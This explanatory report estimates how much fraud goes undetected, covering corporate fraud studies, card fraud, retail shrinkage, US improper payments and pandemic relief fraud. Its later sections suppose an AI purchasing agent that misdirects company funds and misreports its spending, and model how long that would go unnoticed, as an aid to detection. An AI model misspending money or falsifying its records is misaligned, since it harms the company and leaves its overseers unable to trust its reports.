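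The researchers looked at frauds that had begun before the scandal, and assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit them. Suppose that frauds came to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies. On that assumption, at least 6% of the other companies had also committed fraud, so ordinary scrutiny had caught at most one-third of those cases (2% / 6%). The share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may have missed some frauds.

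Their best estimate was that one-third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate varied with the definition of misconduct, from 29% when they counted frauds exposed by auditors to 52% when they counted cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action. They also estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Earlier research had put that figure between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

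The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been twice as likely, the detected share would be two-thirds rather than one-third. Such a large difference is unlikely, because earlier studies found that Andersen's clients did not restate their accounts more often than similar companies. A draft of the study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detected share lower, at one-quarter.

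The one-third figure does not apply to petty theft, because the study concerns companies that mislead investors. One of its examples is the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on illegal price-fixing. Nobody had stolen from Sotheby's, and its accounts broke no accounting rule. Lawyers also have a strong incentive to look for misconduct at large public companies, since a successful lawsuit can settle for millions of dollars. Nobody outside a company has a similar reason to look for a $20,000 expense fraud, although colleagues are much better placed to notice it.

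A rougher estimate covers all types of fraud, including fraud by outsiders. For ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), employees and directors reported known fraud losses of 1.07% of their companies' revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024. Survey participants thought the typical public company actually loses 2.5%. These figures would mean companies know of a little over 40% of their fraud losses, but the 2.5% is an opinion, as is ACFE's better-known estimate of 5% for organisations in general.

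A company could adapt the Andersen method to its own payments. Suppose the example company's normal checks find two false payments in every 1,000 small ones. It could re-examine a random sample of 6,000 of these payments much more thoroughly, asking for proof that each purchase was real. If this revealed 36 false payments in total, or six in every 1,000, the normal checks would be catching only about a third of them. The estimate would be imprecise with so few false payments, but it would measure the type of loss the company wants to know about.

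### If the spender were software

Much of the detection in ACFE's study depends on how people behave. About 84% of the fraudsters showed at least one warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%) or having financial difficulties (29%), according to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026). An AI agent that misdirects funds has no personal finances, so colleagues could not notice either of these two signs.

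| Source of detection | Share of cases in ACFE's study | Would it work for software? |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from employees, customers, suppliers and others | 43% | Partly |
| Checks of records: internal and external audit, management review, document examination, reconciliation, automated monitoring | 43% | Yes, if the records are reliable |
| Surveillance, confession, law enforcement, accident and other methods | 14% | Less predictable |

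These shares cover only detected frauds, so they do not give the chance of catching a piece of software. They do show which channels a company would have to rely on more heavily.

Companies would still receive tips. An employee may notice a charge for computing that the department never ordered, if somebody is responsible for that budget. Customers would still notice overcharging. Suppliers are less likely to complain, because a supplier that receives a real order and prompt payment may not know that nobody authorised the purchase. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, advises companies to tell suppliers and customers how to report suspicions. That would help expose theft by software too, especially if the company also told suppliers which purchases its agents were allowed to make.

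Some warning signs of fraud by people have equivalents in an agent's payment records. In 17% of the cases, the fraudster was unusually close to a supplier or customer. A reviewer could look for an agent that keeps choosing one supplier when others are cheaper. Some organisations also require employees to take holidays or rotate jobs, so that someone else sees their work. A company could do the same with an agent by giving its purchasing to a person or an independent system for two weeks and investigating any change in spending.

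Checks of records need the least adaptation. Wilder recommends having employees submit receipts continuously instead of at the end of the month, and testing for anomalies in "anything that leaves a number trail". Both are easier when software makes the purchases, because it can submit a record with each one. The company would still need to compare those records with bank statements and suppliers' invoices, since an agent that misspends money may also misreport the spending.

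## Losses businesses accept as a cost of operation

Fraud examiners investigate thefts that somebody found and thought worth pursuing. Businesses also expect to lose some money every year and pay for it out of ordinary income, though not all of them know how much they lose. Banks add up individual card frauds, so they can budget for next year's. Shops compare the goods on their shelves with their records, which shows how much is missing but not why. The best-known figure for employee fraud is based on opinion rather than a count of losses.

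### Card fraud

Worldwide losses to card fraud were $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a release from the trade publication Nilson Report. That is 6.43 cents for every $100 that people paid or withdrew with cards, down from 6.58 cents in 2023.

Three other sources give regional rates. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers cards issued by British banks. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area (EEA). The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* covers debit and prepaid cards issued by US banks with assets above $10 billion.

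| Cards covered | Year | Fraud per 100 of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide (Nilson Report) | 2024 | 6.4 cents |
| UK (UK Finance) | 2025 | 5.7 pence |
| EEA (EBA and ECB) | 2024 | 3.3 cents |
| US debit and prepaid, large banks only (Federal Reserve Board) | 2023 | 17.6 cents |

The Federal Reserve counts fraud losses to everyone, while the Nilson Report lists losses to banks, merchants and payment processors but not to cardholders. Despite this difference, the US rate is clearly high. The Nilson Report attributes 26% of the world's card spending and 42% of its card fraud to the United States, which works out at about 10.2 cents of fraud per $100 spent, compared with 5.1 cents elsewhere.

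The Nilson Report points to Americans' online shopping, where fraud is easier, but this cannot fully explain the higher US fraud rate, because fraud is also higher on purchases made with the card in hand. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that fraud on these purchases cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023 for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The comparable rates for all cards were 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the EEA.

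The finance writer Patrick McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, explains who pays when a thief uses a stolen US credit card. The cardholder's bank refunds the charge and recovers the money from the merchant's payment processor, which recovers it from the merchant. McKenzie writes that the loss stops there in the overwhelming majority of cases. Debit cards are different. Multiplying the Federal Reserve's loss rates by each party's share gives roughly these amounts:

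| Who bore the loss on US debit and prepaid cards | 2011, per $100 spent | 2023, per $100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Banks | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Cardholders | Under 0.2 cents | 3.8 cents |

Total fraud per $100 more than doubled, but the banks' own losses hardly changed. In the EEA, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% to more than 87% by country. British banks refund almost every victim.

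These are probably the best-measured losses a business has, but the figures are incomplete. UK Finance counts only confirmed cases, which leaves out charges that cardholders never notice. In the FTC case described earlier, victims noticed only about 6% of the false charges.

### Stock missing at the count

Retailers call missing stock shrinkage, or shrink. Suppose a shop values everything at its selling price. It starts the year with $1,000,000 of stock, receives $5,200,000 of deliveries and sells $5,000,000. It should have $1,200,000 left. If staff count only $1,120,000, shrink is $80,000, or 1.6% of sales.

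The count does not show what happened to the $80,000. Shoplifters or employees may have taken the goods, or a supplier may have delivered less than it charged for. Some of the goods may never have existed, for instance if a clerk recorded 100 coats when the shop had ordered and paid for 90.

For three decades, most people quoting a US figure for shrink used the annual survey by the National Retail Federation, a trade association. The last survey put average shrink near 1.6% of sales in 2022. KQED reports that the federation used this rate to calculate a national loss of $112 billion, and attributed about 36% of it to theft by outsiders, 29% to theft by employees and 27% to errors. By those figures, theft cost retailers about 1% of sales and errors about 0.4%.

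The dollar total is much less reliable than the rate. The National Retail Federation's *2019 National Retail Security Survey* (2019) reported average shrink of 1.38% and a national loss of $50.6 billion. The rate rose by about a sixth between the two surveys, while the dollar figure more than doubled. Dividing each loss by its rate gives national sales of $3.7 trillion in the earlier survey and $7 trillion in the later one. Shoppers spent heavily in 2022, but the federation's own figures for 2025 imply retail sales of only about $5.4 trillion, so it had probably switched to a broader measure of sales for the later survey.

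The split between theft and error is also doubtful. Brand Elverston, who has worked in retail security for more than two decades, told Retail Dive that no retailer tracks losses item by item well enough to know how much each cause contributes. Some large retailers skipped the survey's questions about shrink because they do not publish those numbers.

In 2023 the federation withdrew its claim that organised crime caused nearly half of all shrink, after Retail Dive questioned it. According to Fortune (2023), an analyst had combined the federation's survey with a figure of $45 billion from testimony to the US Senate in 2021. A federation official could not confirm the source of the $45 billion, but noted that total shrink in an older survey was about the same amount. An old estimate of all missing stock may therefore have been mistaken for an estimate of what gangs stole.

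The National Retail Federation ended its series on shrink in 2024, after 32 reports. It told Retail Dive that such a broad study no longer captured the industry's main problems. The study that replaced the series counts crimes instead. In the federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026), 66 companies with about a third of US retail sales reported 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, while other kinds of theft and fraud by outsiders increased.

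Counting incidents gives retailers better information about causes, because each incident has a description. But it misses thefts that nobody saw, which the old measure included. The announcement gives no overall shrink rate, so the federation's latest figure is still the 1.6% for 2022, now four years old.

### Known fraud and guesses at the total

The ACFE's estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year comes from asking fraud examiners what they think a typical organisation loses. The examiners know their own cases well, but they cannot count undetected frauds.

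Known losses are much lower. The median was just over 1% of revenue in the survey described earlier, ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025). That figure includes fraud by outsiders, so losses from employee fraud must be lower still.

The 1% is closer to a measurement, but it still has problems. The survey was anonymous, and only 396 of the 1,049 responses were usable. Of the company employees who took part, 60% were fraud investigators or internal auditors, and companies that employ such people may have more fraud than others or may find more of it. The figure also omits frauds that began in 2023 or 2024 and had not yet been discovered. Some of these problems may make the figure too high and others too low, so 1% is not a safe minimum for the typical company.

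The same survey's median guess of 2.5% for total losses depended on who was answering:

| Who was asked | Median guess, share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Directors and audit committee members | 2% |
| Company employees | 3% |
| Consultants, external auditors and regulators | 4% |

The highest guesses came from people outside the companies, who see the least of the companies' records. Some are consultants, who may benefit if clients think fraud is common. Employees' guesses were about three times the known losses that companies reported. They may believe that most fraud goes undetected, or that other companies are worse than their own.

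A loss of 5% of revenue looks high for a company of the example's size with ordinary controls. It would be $50 million a year, or half of the company's pre-tax profit. The median fraud in ACFE's cases from large organisations cost $145,000, so the loss would equal about 345 such frauds. A few very large frauds could make up much of the total, and outsiders would commit some of them. Even so, a loss of 1%, or about 69 median frauds, is easier to believe.

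### Why the best amount of fraud is not zero

Many businesses could reduce these losses further but choose not to. McKenzie compares fraud with marketing. A company would not hire a marketing director whose goal was to spend nothing, so it should not want a fraud director whose goal is to lose nothing. Both directors should consider what the company would gain from an additional dollar.

Suppose the example company would lose $4 million a year to fraud if it had no controls, and every $500,000 it spends on controls halves the loss. If *x* is its yearly spending on controls in millions of dollars, then

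total cost = *x* + 4 × 0.5²ˣ

Each additional control increases the total cost of controls and reduces fraud losses by less than the one before.

| Cost of controls | Fraud loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| $3,000,000 | $62,500 | $3,062,500 |

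The total of control spending and fraud losses is lowest, at about $1.96 million, when the company spends $1.24 million on controls and loses $720,000 to fraud. At that point, another dollar spent on controls prevents one dollar of fraud. Raising spending from $2 million to $3 million would prevent only $187,500 of fraud, and no amount of spending would bring the loss to zero.

This applies the earlier cost test for reviewing one payment to a whole company. McKenzie also counts the sales lost when a control drives away honest customers, which the earlier test left out. Each extra box on an online order form makes some people give up. A shop that insisted on meeting every buyer in person would have very little fraud but would lose most of its sales.

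This cost explains why some sellers tolerate far more fraud than others. Let *m* be the seller's profit margin as a share of the price, and *q* the chance that an order is fraudulent. Accepting a fraudulent order costs the seller the goods, which is 1 − *m* of the price. Refusing an honest order costs it the profit, *m*. Accepting the order is worthwhile if

*q* × (1 − *m*) < (1 − *q*) × *m*

which simplifies to *q* < *m*. A software company with a 90% margin would gain on average by accepting an order that was 80% likely to be fraudulent. A shop selling games consoles at a 10% margin should refuse one with a 15% chance of fraud. In practice the software company would be stricter, because disputed payments bring extra fees and card networks can penalise sellers with too many of them. But the formula fits McKenzie's observation that sellers of expensive hardware screen far more orders than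 sellers of software do.

The argument for accepting some losses is convincing, but it does not show that any particular company accepts the right amount. The summary of *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, an episode of McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, makes this point about government health spending. It accepts that the best amount of fraud is above zero but suggests that fairly routine work could still stop tens of billions of dollars of it. A company can test whether its own losses are too high by adding one control for a few months and comparing the savings with the cost.

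### When someone else pays

The calculation assumes that the company choosing the controls also bears the losses. McKenzie acknowledges that this is often untrue, and cites identity theft as a case where businesses can spend "other people's risk budgets".

If customers bear half of the example company's fraud losses, the company minimises the cost of controls plus only half of the fraud. It cuts its spending on controls from $1.24 million to $740,000, and fraud doubles to $1.44 million. The company's own costs fall to $1.46 million, so its managers may think they have made a good decision, but the total cost to the company and its customers rises from $1.96 million to $2.18 million.

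US banks may accept some debit card fraud as a cost of operation. They control many of the defences against it, and their fraud losses per $100 spent have barely changed since 2011, while those of merchants and cardholders have risen sharply. Shopping also moved online, where merchants bear more of the loss, so this doesn't prove that the banks neglected their defences. But Hayashi found that cardholders' losses rose between 2021 and 2023 for both online and in-person purchases, and cites research showing that financially vulnerable people are more likely to suffer them.

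Regulators can change who bears a loss. British banks must now reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, and in the first year of the rules, victims got back 88% of the losses covered. Losses to such scams still rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, although some of those scams had begun years earlier. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute, since 66% of the scams start online. It represents banks and so has an interest in this, but the calculation above supports its position, because a company that could stop a fraud cheaply has little reason to do so if it bears none of the loss.

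### Losses that grow or change behind a steady total

Another objection is that tolerating fraud can attract more of it. McKenzie's *The fraud supply chain* describes organised fraud as an industry with specialised jobs, recruiters and professional forums. Professional fraudsters look for the easiest targets, so a business that becomes known for paying small false claims should expect to receive more of them.

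Suppose, in the example, that the company's reputation doubles the amount it would lose to fraud without controls, from $4 million to $8 million. If it keeps spending $1.24 million on controls, its fraud loss doubles to $1.44 million. Its best response is to spend another $500,000, which brings the loss back to $720,000. A company deciding whether to ignore a type of fraud should account for that future cost.

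Losses to card fraud in Britain were almost flat in 2025, at £594.9 million, but keeping them there required banks to stop more attempted fraud. They stopped £1.33 billion, 12% more than in 2024.

The type of fraud can also change while the total stays steady. The number of British card fraud cases rose 11% in 2025, to 3.78 million, while the average loss per case was £158, down from £410 ten years earlier. In the United States, total debit fraud rose only from 17.5 to 17.6 cents per $100 between 2021 and 2023, but prepaid card fraud rose from $2.22 to $3.13.

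The same could happen inside the example company. Suppose it budgets for $720,000 of losses, and last year all of that came from suppliers overcharging. This year the overcharges fall to $520,000, but a faulty AI purchasing agent wastes $200,000. The total is unchanged, so a manager who checks only that figure would see nothing unusual.

Card companies may soon face a similar problem. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* projects another fall in the fraud rate for 2025, but identifies cardholders' use of AI buying agents as a new factor. Businesses can reduce the risk by budgeting for losses from each cause separately and investigating any that change quickly, even if the total is on target. This is easy for card fraud, where every case has a record, but much harder for shrink.

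### The rates applied to the example company

The next table applies the main loss rates to the example company's $1 billion in revenue. The first row assumes that customers pay for everything by card, and the shrinkage row assumes that the company is a retailer. The categories overlap, so adding the amounts would count some losses twice.

| Type of loss | Share of revenue | Yearly amount | Would it be unexplained? |
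|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, worldwide rate | 0.064% | $643,000 | No, each case has a record |
| Known fraud of all kinds | 1.06% | $10.6 million | No |
| Retail shrinkage | 1.6% | $16 million | Mostly: the total is known, but the causes are largely estimates |
| All fraud, survey participants' guess | 2.5% | $25 million | $14.4 million, the part above known fraud |
| All fraud, fraud examiners' guess | 5% | $50 million | $39.4 million, the part above known fraud |

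The losses of $14.4 million and $39.4 million may not exist. If they do, most of the money was probably recorded as ordinary expenses, like the false consulting invoice, and nobody at the company knows it is missing.

A retailer knows about its $16 million shortfall. The amount is more than three times the example company's overall materiality of $5 million, but the auditor need not be concerned about it once the retailer has written it off.

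## Improper payments and pandemic relief fraud in government

US federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025. Companies rarely publish the losses they accept, but federal agencies must estimate theirs every year, and auditors have criticised the results for decades. In 2020 the government dropped some of its usual checks to pay pandemic relief quickly, and fraudsters took at least tens of billions of dollars.

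### What counts as improper

US law defines an improper payment as one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Examples include benefits for people who do not qualify, duplicate payments, and payments for goods that never arrived. Agencies must also count a payment if the documents are too poor to show whether it was right. GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, divides the 2025 total into four types:

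| Type | Example, for a benefit of $1,000 | Total in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | The agency pays $1,200 | $153.1 billion (82%) |
| Unknown | The agency pays $1,000, but the file does not show whether the claimant qualifies | $14.3 billion (8%) |
| Underpayment | The agency pays $900 | $10.0 billion (5%) |
| Technically improper | The right person gets $1,000, but the agency breaks a rule in paying it | $8.4 billion (5%) |

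Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation. It is not a separate type of improper payment, and it can underlie an overpayment or an unknown payment. All fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments result from honest mistakes.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* puts the government's possible savings at only a fraction of the $186 billion. Correcting underpayments would cost money, and recipients were entitled to the technically improper payments.

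### How agencies make the estimates

An agency must assess each programme that spends more than $10 million a year at least once every three years. It must publish an estimate of the programme's improper and unknown payments if they are likely to exceed $100 million, or to exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's spending.

Reviewers estimate improper payments by examining the documents behind a random sample of payments and scaling up the errors. If a programme makes $10 billion of equal-sized payments and reviewers find that 24 of a sample of 400 (6%) were wholly improper, they estimate $600 million in improper payments, with a margin of error of about $230 million.

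This method works for finding missing documents and arithmetic mistakes but is poor at finding fraud. Reviewers check whether a document is in the file, but their procedures are not designed to detect whether it is false.

Some large programmes are also missing from the estimates of improper payments. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which spent about $16.5 billion in fiscal 2025, has no estimate. The Department of Health and Human Services says it cannot produce one because the law does not let it require the necessary data from states. In 2022, GAO asked Congress to consider changing this, but Congress had not done so by April 2026. GAO also found that agencies failed to report estimates for nine programmes susceptible to improper payments in fiscal 2023.

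Inspectors general, who audit and investigate individual agencies, consider some of the published estimates unreliable. GAO's *Small Business Administration*, released in November 2026, criticises the methods of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the main pandemic loan programmes. The SBA assumed that small and large loans were equally likely to be improper but did not record why. It also did not consider whether its estimates for the pandemic loans reflected known fraud risks.

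### The largest programmes and the trend

Eight programmes each reported at least $5 billion of improper payments in fiscal 2025:

| Programme | Improper payments | Share of the programme's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) | $37.4 billion | 6.1% |
| Medicare Fee-for-Service (health cover, mainly for older people) | $28.8 billion | 6.6% |
| Medicare Advantage (the same, through private insurers) | $23.7 billion | 6.1% |
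| Earned Income Tax Credit (for low-paid workers) | $21.1 billion | 32.7% |
| Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food benefits) | $10.2 billion | 10.9% |
| Shuttered Venue Operators Grant (pandemic aid for theatres and similar venues) | $10.1 billion | 68.9% |
| Supplemental Security Income (for older or disabled people with low incomes) | $7.3 billion | 11.6% |
| Unemployment insurance | $5.6 billion | 14.9% |

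The venue grants show how far an improper payment rate can differ from a fraud rate. The SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) estimated that fraud in these grants was well below 1%. Two years later, the agency reported that 68.9% of the money had been paid improperly. Both figures could be right if most of the improper payments involved missing documents or ineligible expenses, although the SBA wrote the 2023 report partly to defend its record. The SBA published this first estimate of improper payments about four years after the grants began in 2021.

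Reported improper payments, not adjusted for inflation, rose from $35 billion in fiscal 2003 to a peak of $281 billion in 2021. They fell to $162 billion in 2024, mainly because pandemic programmes ended, and then rose by $24 billion in 2025. About $16 billion of the 2025 figure comes from four programmes that had given no separate estimate the year before, so much of the latest rise comes from better reporting. The total since 2003 is about $3 trillion.

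### The 2024 estimate of fraud

Because these samples miss so much fraud, GAO used another method in *Fraud Risk Management* (2024). It estimated that the federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The range equals about 3% to 7% of average federal obligations, the amounts the government commits to pay. The estimate excludes fraud against tax revenue, such as false claims for tax credits.

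The top of GAO's fraud estimate range is higher than any year's total for improper payments. This is possible even if all fraudulent payments are improper, because the estimate covers every federal programme and includes frauds that a review of documents would miss.

GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. GAO collected the number and size of fraud cases from the inspectors general of 12 agencies, which make about 90% of federal obligations. Where an agency had no dollar figures for less certain cases, GAO derived the amounts from the more certain cases.

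The next table shows a simplified version for an invented agency. The case numbers are made up, and the average losses are the midpoints of ranges that GAO used.

| Category | Cases | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court or similar body found fraud | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100 million |
| The case ended in a remedy, with no formal finding of guilt | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100 million |
| Officials investigated, but nobody took the case further | 400 | $625,000 | $250 million |
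| Officials noticed possible fraud but did not fully investigate | 2,000 | $234,000 | $469 million |
| Nobody noticed | 2,500 | $234,000 | $586 million |
| All | 5,100 | | $1,505 million |

The third average is lower because GAO drew it from between 25% and 100% of the category above. GAO drew the fourth from between 0% and 100% of the third, then reduced it further because up to half of these cases might involve no loss. In one version of the model, the number of unnoticed cases equals the three middle categories combined.

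In this example, proven fraud is 7% of the total, while 70% comes from cases that nobody noticed or fully investigated. GAO ran its simulation 1,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 90% of results. This does not mean that the true figure has a 90% chance of being in the range, because the assumptions could be wrong. GAO tried 12 models of undetected fraud, which gave broadly consistent results, but acknowledged that the real loss could be outside its range.

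GAO also compared its result with other estimates, but one was the fraud examiners' 5% guess, which adds little support. GAO had adjusted the model when its interim figures for an agency differed materially from other information, so some of the agreement came from those adjustments.

### The budget office's objections

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending for the president, agreed that GAO should have better data but rejected its fraud estimate. Jason Miller, then OMB's deputy director for management, wrote that the range was "simply not plausible", according to The Georgia Virtue's *White House says $521 billion annual federal fraud estimate ‘not plausible’*. OMB objected that GAO had used a simulation instead of adding up each programme's losses, and that it had not shared its method. GAO replied that its data came from the agencies' own inspectors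 general and that it had published a detailed appendix and met OMB staff several times.

OMB's best argument was that some federal spending, such as interest on the national debt, offers little opportunity for fraud, so the losses must be concentrated in the rest. Federal obligations averaged almost $8 trillion a year. If 40% of that were free of fraud, fraud would have to take about 11% of the remaining $4.8 trillion to reach the top of GAO's range. GAO found a similar rate in pandemic unemployment benefits.

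GAO objected that nobody should apply its percentages to part of the budget, and that OMB had no data to show which spending was safe. But OMB's test seems fair, because the estimated losses must occur in some part of the budget. The test is a good reason not to quote $521 billion as the loss in a normal year, and GAO itself associates the top of the range with high-risk periods such as the pandemic. The test is a much weaker argument against the bottom of the range, which would require a loss of about 5% on the same spending.

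OMB has since changed its position. Under the Trump administration, a spokesman said that annual fraud losses were "certainly numbering in the hundreds of billions" (Rowland, *OMB says fraud losses 'in the hundreds of billions' annually*). The change does not seem to reflect better data. As of March 2026, OMB had no progress to report on GAO's two recommendations for collecting such data, and GAO has no plans to update the estimate.

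### Pandemic relief without the usual checks

Three relief programmes suffered especially large frauds. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) offered businesses loans through private lenders, and the government repaid a loan if the borrower spent it on wages and other permitted costs. The Small Business Administration (SBA) lent directly to businesses under the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme. In the third programme, states paid expanded unemployment benefits with federal money.

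The Federal Emergency Management Agency was already verifying the identity and address of people seeking disaster aid by 2009, but the PPP opened in 2020 without a comparable check, according to the Federal News Network commentary *Twenty years, four agencies, one unanswered question* (2026). PPP lenders could largely rely on borrowers' own certifications. Congress barred the SBA from requiring tax returns for the disaster loans. A new unemployment programme for the self-employed and others at first accepted applicants' own statements that they had lost work because of the pandemic.

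The SBA restored several checks in 2021. It began screening PPP applications before approval and comparing disaster loan applications with tax records. It also checked both types of application against Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that identifies people and businesses that may be ineligible for federal money, for instance because they have died or the government has barred them.

According to the SBA, these checks made a large difference. DeVries (2023), in *Response to COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape*, a letter from the SBA's lending office to its inspector general, estimated that 86% of the likely fraud occurred in the first nine months. Much of the SBA's lending also took place in those months, so the missing checks do not explain the whole 86%.

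Estimates of the total loss differ widely:

| Programme | Source | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|
| PPP and disaster loans | SBA's inspector general, 2023 | $200 billion "potentially" fraudulent |
| SBA's pandemic relief programmes | SBA, 2023 | $36 billion "likely" fraudulent |
| PPP and disaster loans | SBA, 2026 | $39 billion suspected |
| Unemployment insurance | GAO, 2023 | $100 billion to $135 billion |

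DeVries disputed the inspector general's estimate of $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans. The SBA's own estimate was $36 billion. The figures differ partly because a loan with a warning sign counts as potentially fraudulent even if an innocent explanation later emerges. The true figure could be well below $200 billion, but the SBA had an interest in a low estimate, and its figure leaves out any fraud that its reviewers did not recognise.

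The unemployment estimate is better supported because GAO used a statistical sample. It covers April 2020 to May 2023 and equals 11% to 15% of the unemployment benefits paid in that period. GAO's analysis suggested higher rates in the new programme for the self-employed and others.

Britain made a similar choice with its Bounce Back Loans, which opened in May 2020. Businesses could borrow up to £50,000 on the basis of their own statements, and lenders did not have to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. The government guaranteed the whole loan, so a bank that lent to a fraudster could expect the taxpayer to cover the loss. Lenders paid out about £47 billion. An early official estimate put fraud at 11% of the loans, or £4.9 billion, but the government later lowered that estimate.

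Speed mattered in 2020 because a business could close while waiting for a loan. But once the systems are in place, a computer can quickly match an application against tax records or a list of dead people. Agencies could have prepared such checks before the emergency. Without them, they relied on recovering improper payments afterwards.

### Recovering the money

By September 2026 the SBA had suspended 870,000 borrowers over the $39 billion of suspected fraud and was sending letters demanding repayment (U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026)). Prosecutors' national campaign against PPP fraud that summer involved more than 160 defendants and about $245 million of intended losses, or 0.6% of the suspected total.

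GAO found that the SBA recovered less than 1% of the $616.2 million in overpayments it identified across all its programmes in fiscal 2025, compared with 62% for the government as a whole. The SBA figure covers one year's overpayments, not everything recovered since 2020, but it suggests the government will not recover most of the missing pandemic money.

The $39 billion averages about $45,000 per suspended borrower, close to the false $40,000 invoice at the example company. Small cases are expensive to pursue individually. Officials at one inspector general's office told GAO that they generally opened certain contract fraud investigations only if the estimated loss was at least $500,000, while the minimum for some types of direct assistance was $30,000. A fraud below the threshold could therefore go uninvestigated even after someone had noticed it.

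### What the auditors do about it

GAO audits the US government's consolidated accounts, which combine those of all its agencies. It declined to give an opinion on them for every year from fiscal 1997, the first year audited, to at least fiscal 2024. GAO could not obtain enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were accurate, mainly because of poor records at the Department of Defense, mismatched records of transactions between agencies, and weaknesses in how the government compiles the figures.

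GAO has reported improper payments as a material weakness since fiscal 1997, because the government cannot determine their full extent or show that it is taking suitable action to reduce them. The amounts are large enough to matter. If materiality were set at 1% of spending, as for a not-for-profit body, the threshold for a government that spends $8 trillion would be $80 billion, and improper payments in 2025 were more than twice that.

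Even so, improper payments can leave the totals in the accounts correct, as the false consulting invoice did. Fraudulent loans are more likely to distort the accounts, because the government records a loan as an asset and may overestimate how much borrowers will repay.

The problem has persisted despite years of audit findings. Inspectors general found that 12 of the 24 largest agencies fully complied with the rules on improper payments in fiscal 2024, the same number as in 2012. The government can continue to tax and borrow even if its auditor refuses to give an opinion, whereas a listed company in that position would soon have trouble with regulators and lenders.

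These losses were large enough to see, and they persisted even though agencies published many of them every year. The pandemic frauds grew so large mainly because agencies paid before checking. Some of the remedies are simple. In March 2022, GAO recommended that Congress make ten changes, including giving Do Not Pay permanent access to the Social Security Administration's full death records. The president signed that change into law in February 2026, and it takes effect on 27 December. The other nine recommendations were still open as of April 2026.

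## How much a delegated system could misdirect before anyone noticed

Like the agencies that ran pandemic relief, the example company pays some bills before anyone checks them. It makes 120,000 payments under $500 each year, totaling $18 million, with little or no review. Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes all of these payments and misdirects 1% of the money, by mistake or by design. The company would lose $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, through about 100 of its 10,000 monthly small payments. Nobody has measured such a rate, so the 1% is an assumption of the kind a firm makes when it sets limits.

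The year-end audit would probably not find the problem. The auditor does not list misstatements below $250,000, and the yearly loss is smaller than that. A sample of 111 payments would also have only about a 3% chance of including a misdirected one.

### A constant chance of discovery

The company has other checks, and these do not depend on materiality. A simple model gives each check a fixed chance of exposing the problem in any month:

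| Check | Chance of discovery each month |
|---|---|
| Audit sample of 111 payments, spread over the year | 0.3% |
| Reconciliation with bank and supplier statements | 1.0% |
| Questions from managers about their budgets | 2.0% |
| Tips and supplier queries | 2.5% |
| All checks together | 5.7% |

Only the first figure comes from a calculation. The others are guesses, chosen so that the total matches the 12-month median duration of the frauds in ACFE's study. Without the audit sample, the median would rise by less than a month.

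If *M* is the median number of months to discovery, the chance that the problem is still undiscovered after *t* months is 0.5^(*t*/*M*). The mean time to discovery is *M* / 0.693, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The mean is longer than the median because a few cases last for years. With a loss of *m* dollars a month,

expected total = *m* × *M* / 0.693

If the median time to detection is 12 months, the mean is about 17 months, so losses of $15,000 a month average about $260,000 in total. In any one case, the total has an even chance of staying below $180,000 and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding $600,000.

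ACFE also reports how many frauds lasted for various lengths of time, which allows a rough test of the model:

| Time before discovery | Share of ACFE's cases | Share in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | 29% |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | 21% |
| 13 to 24 months | 22% | 25% |
| 25 to 60 months | 17% | 22% |
| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% |

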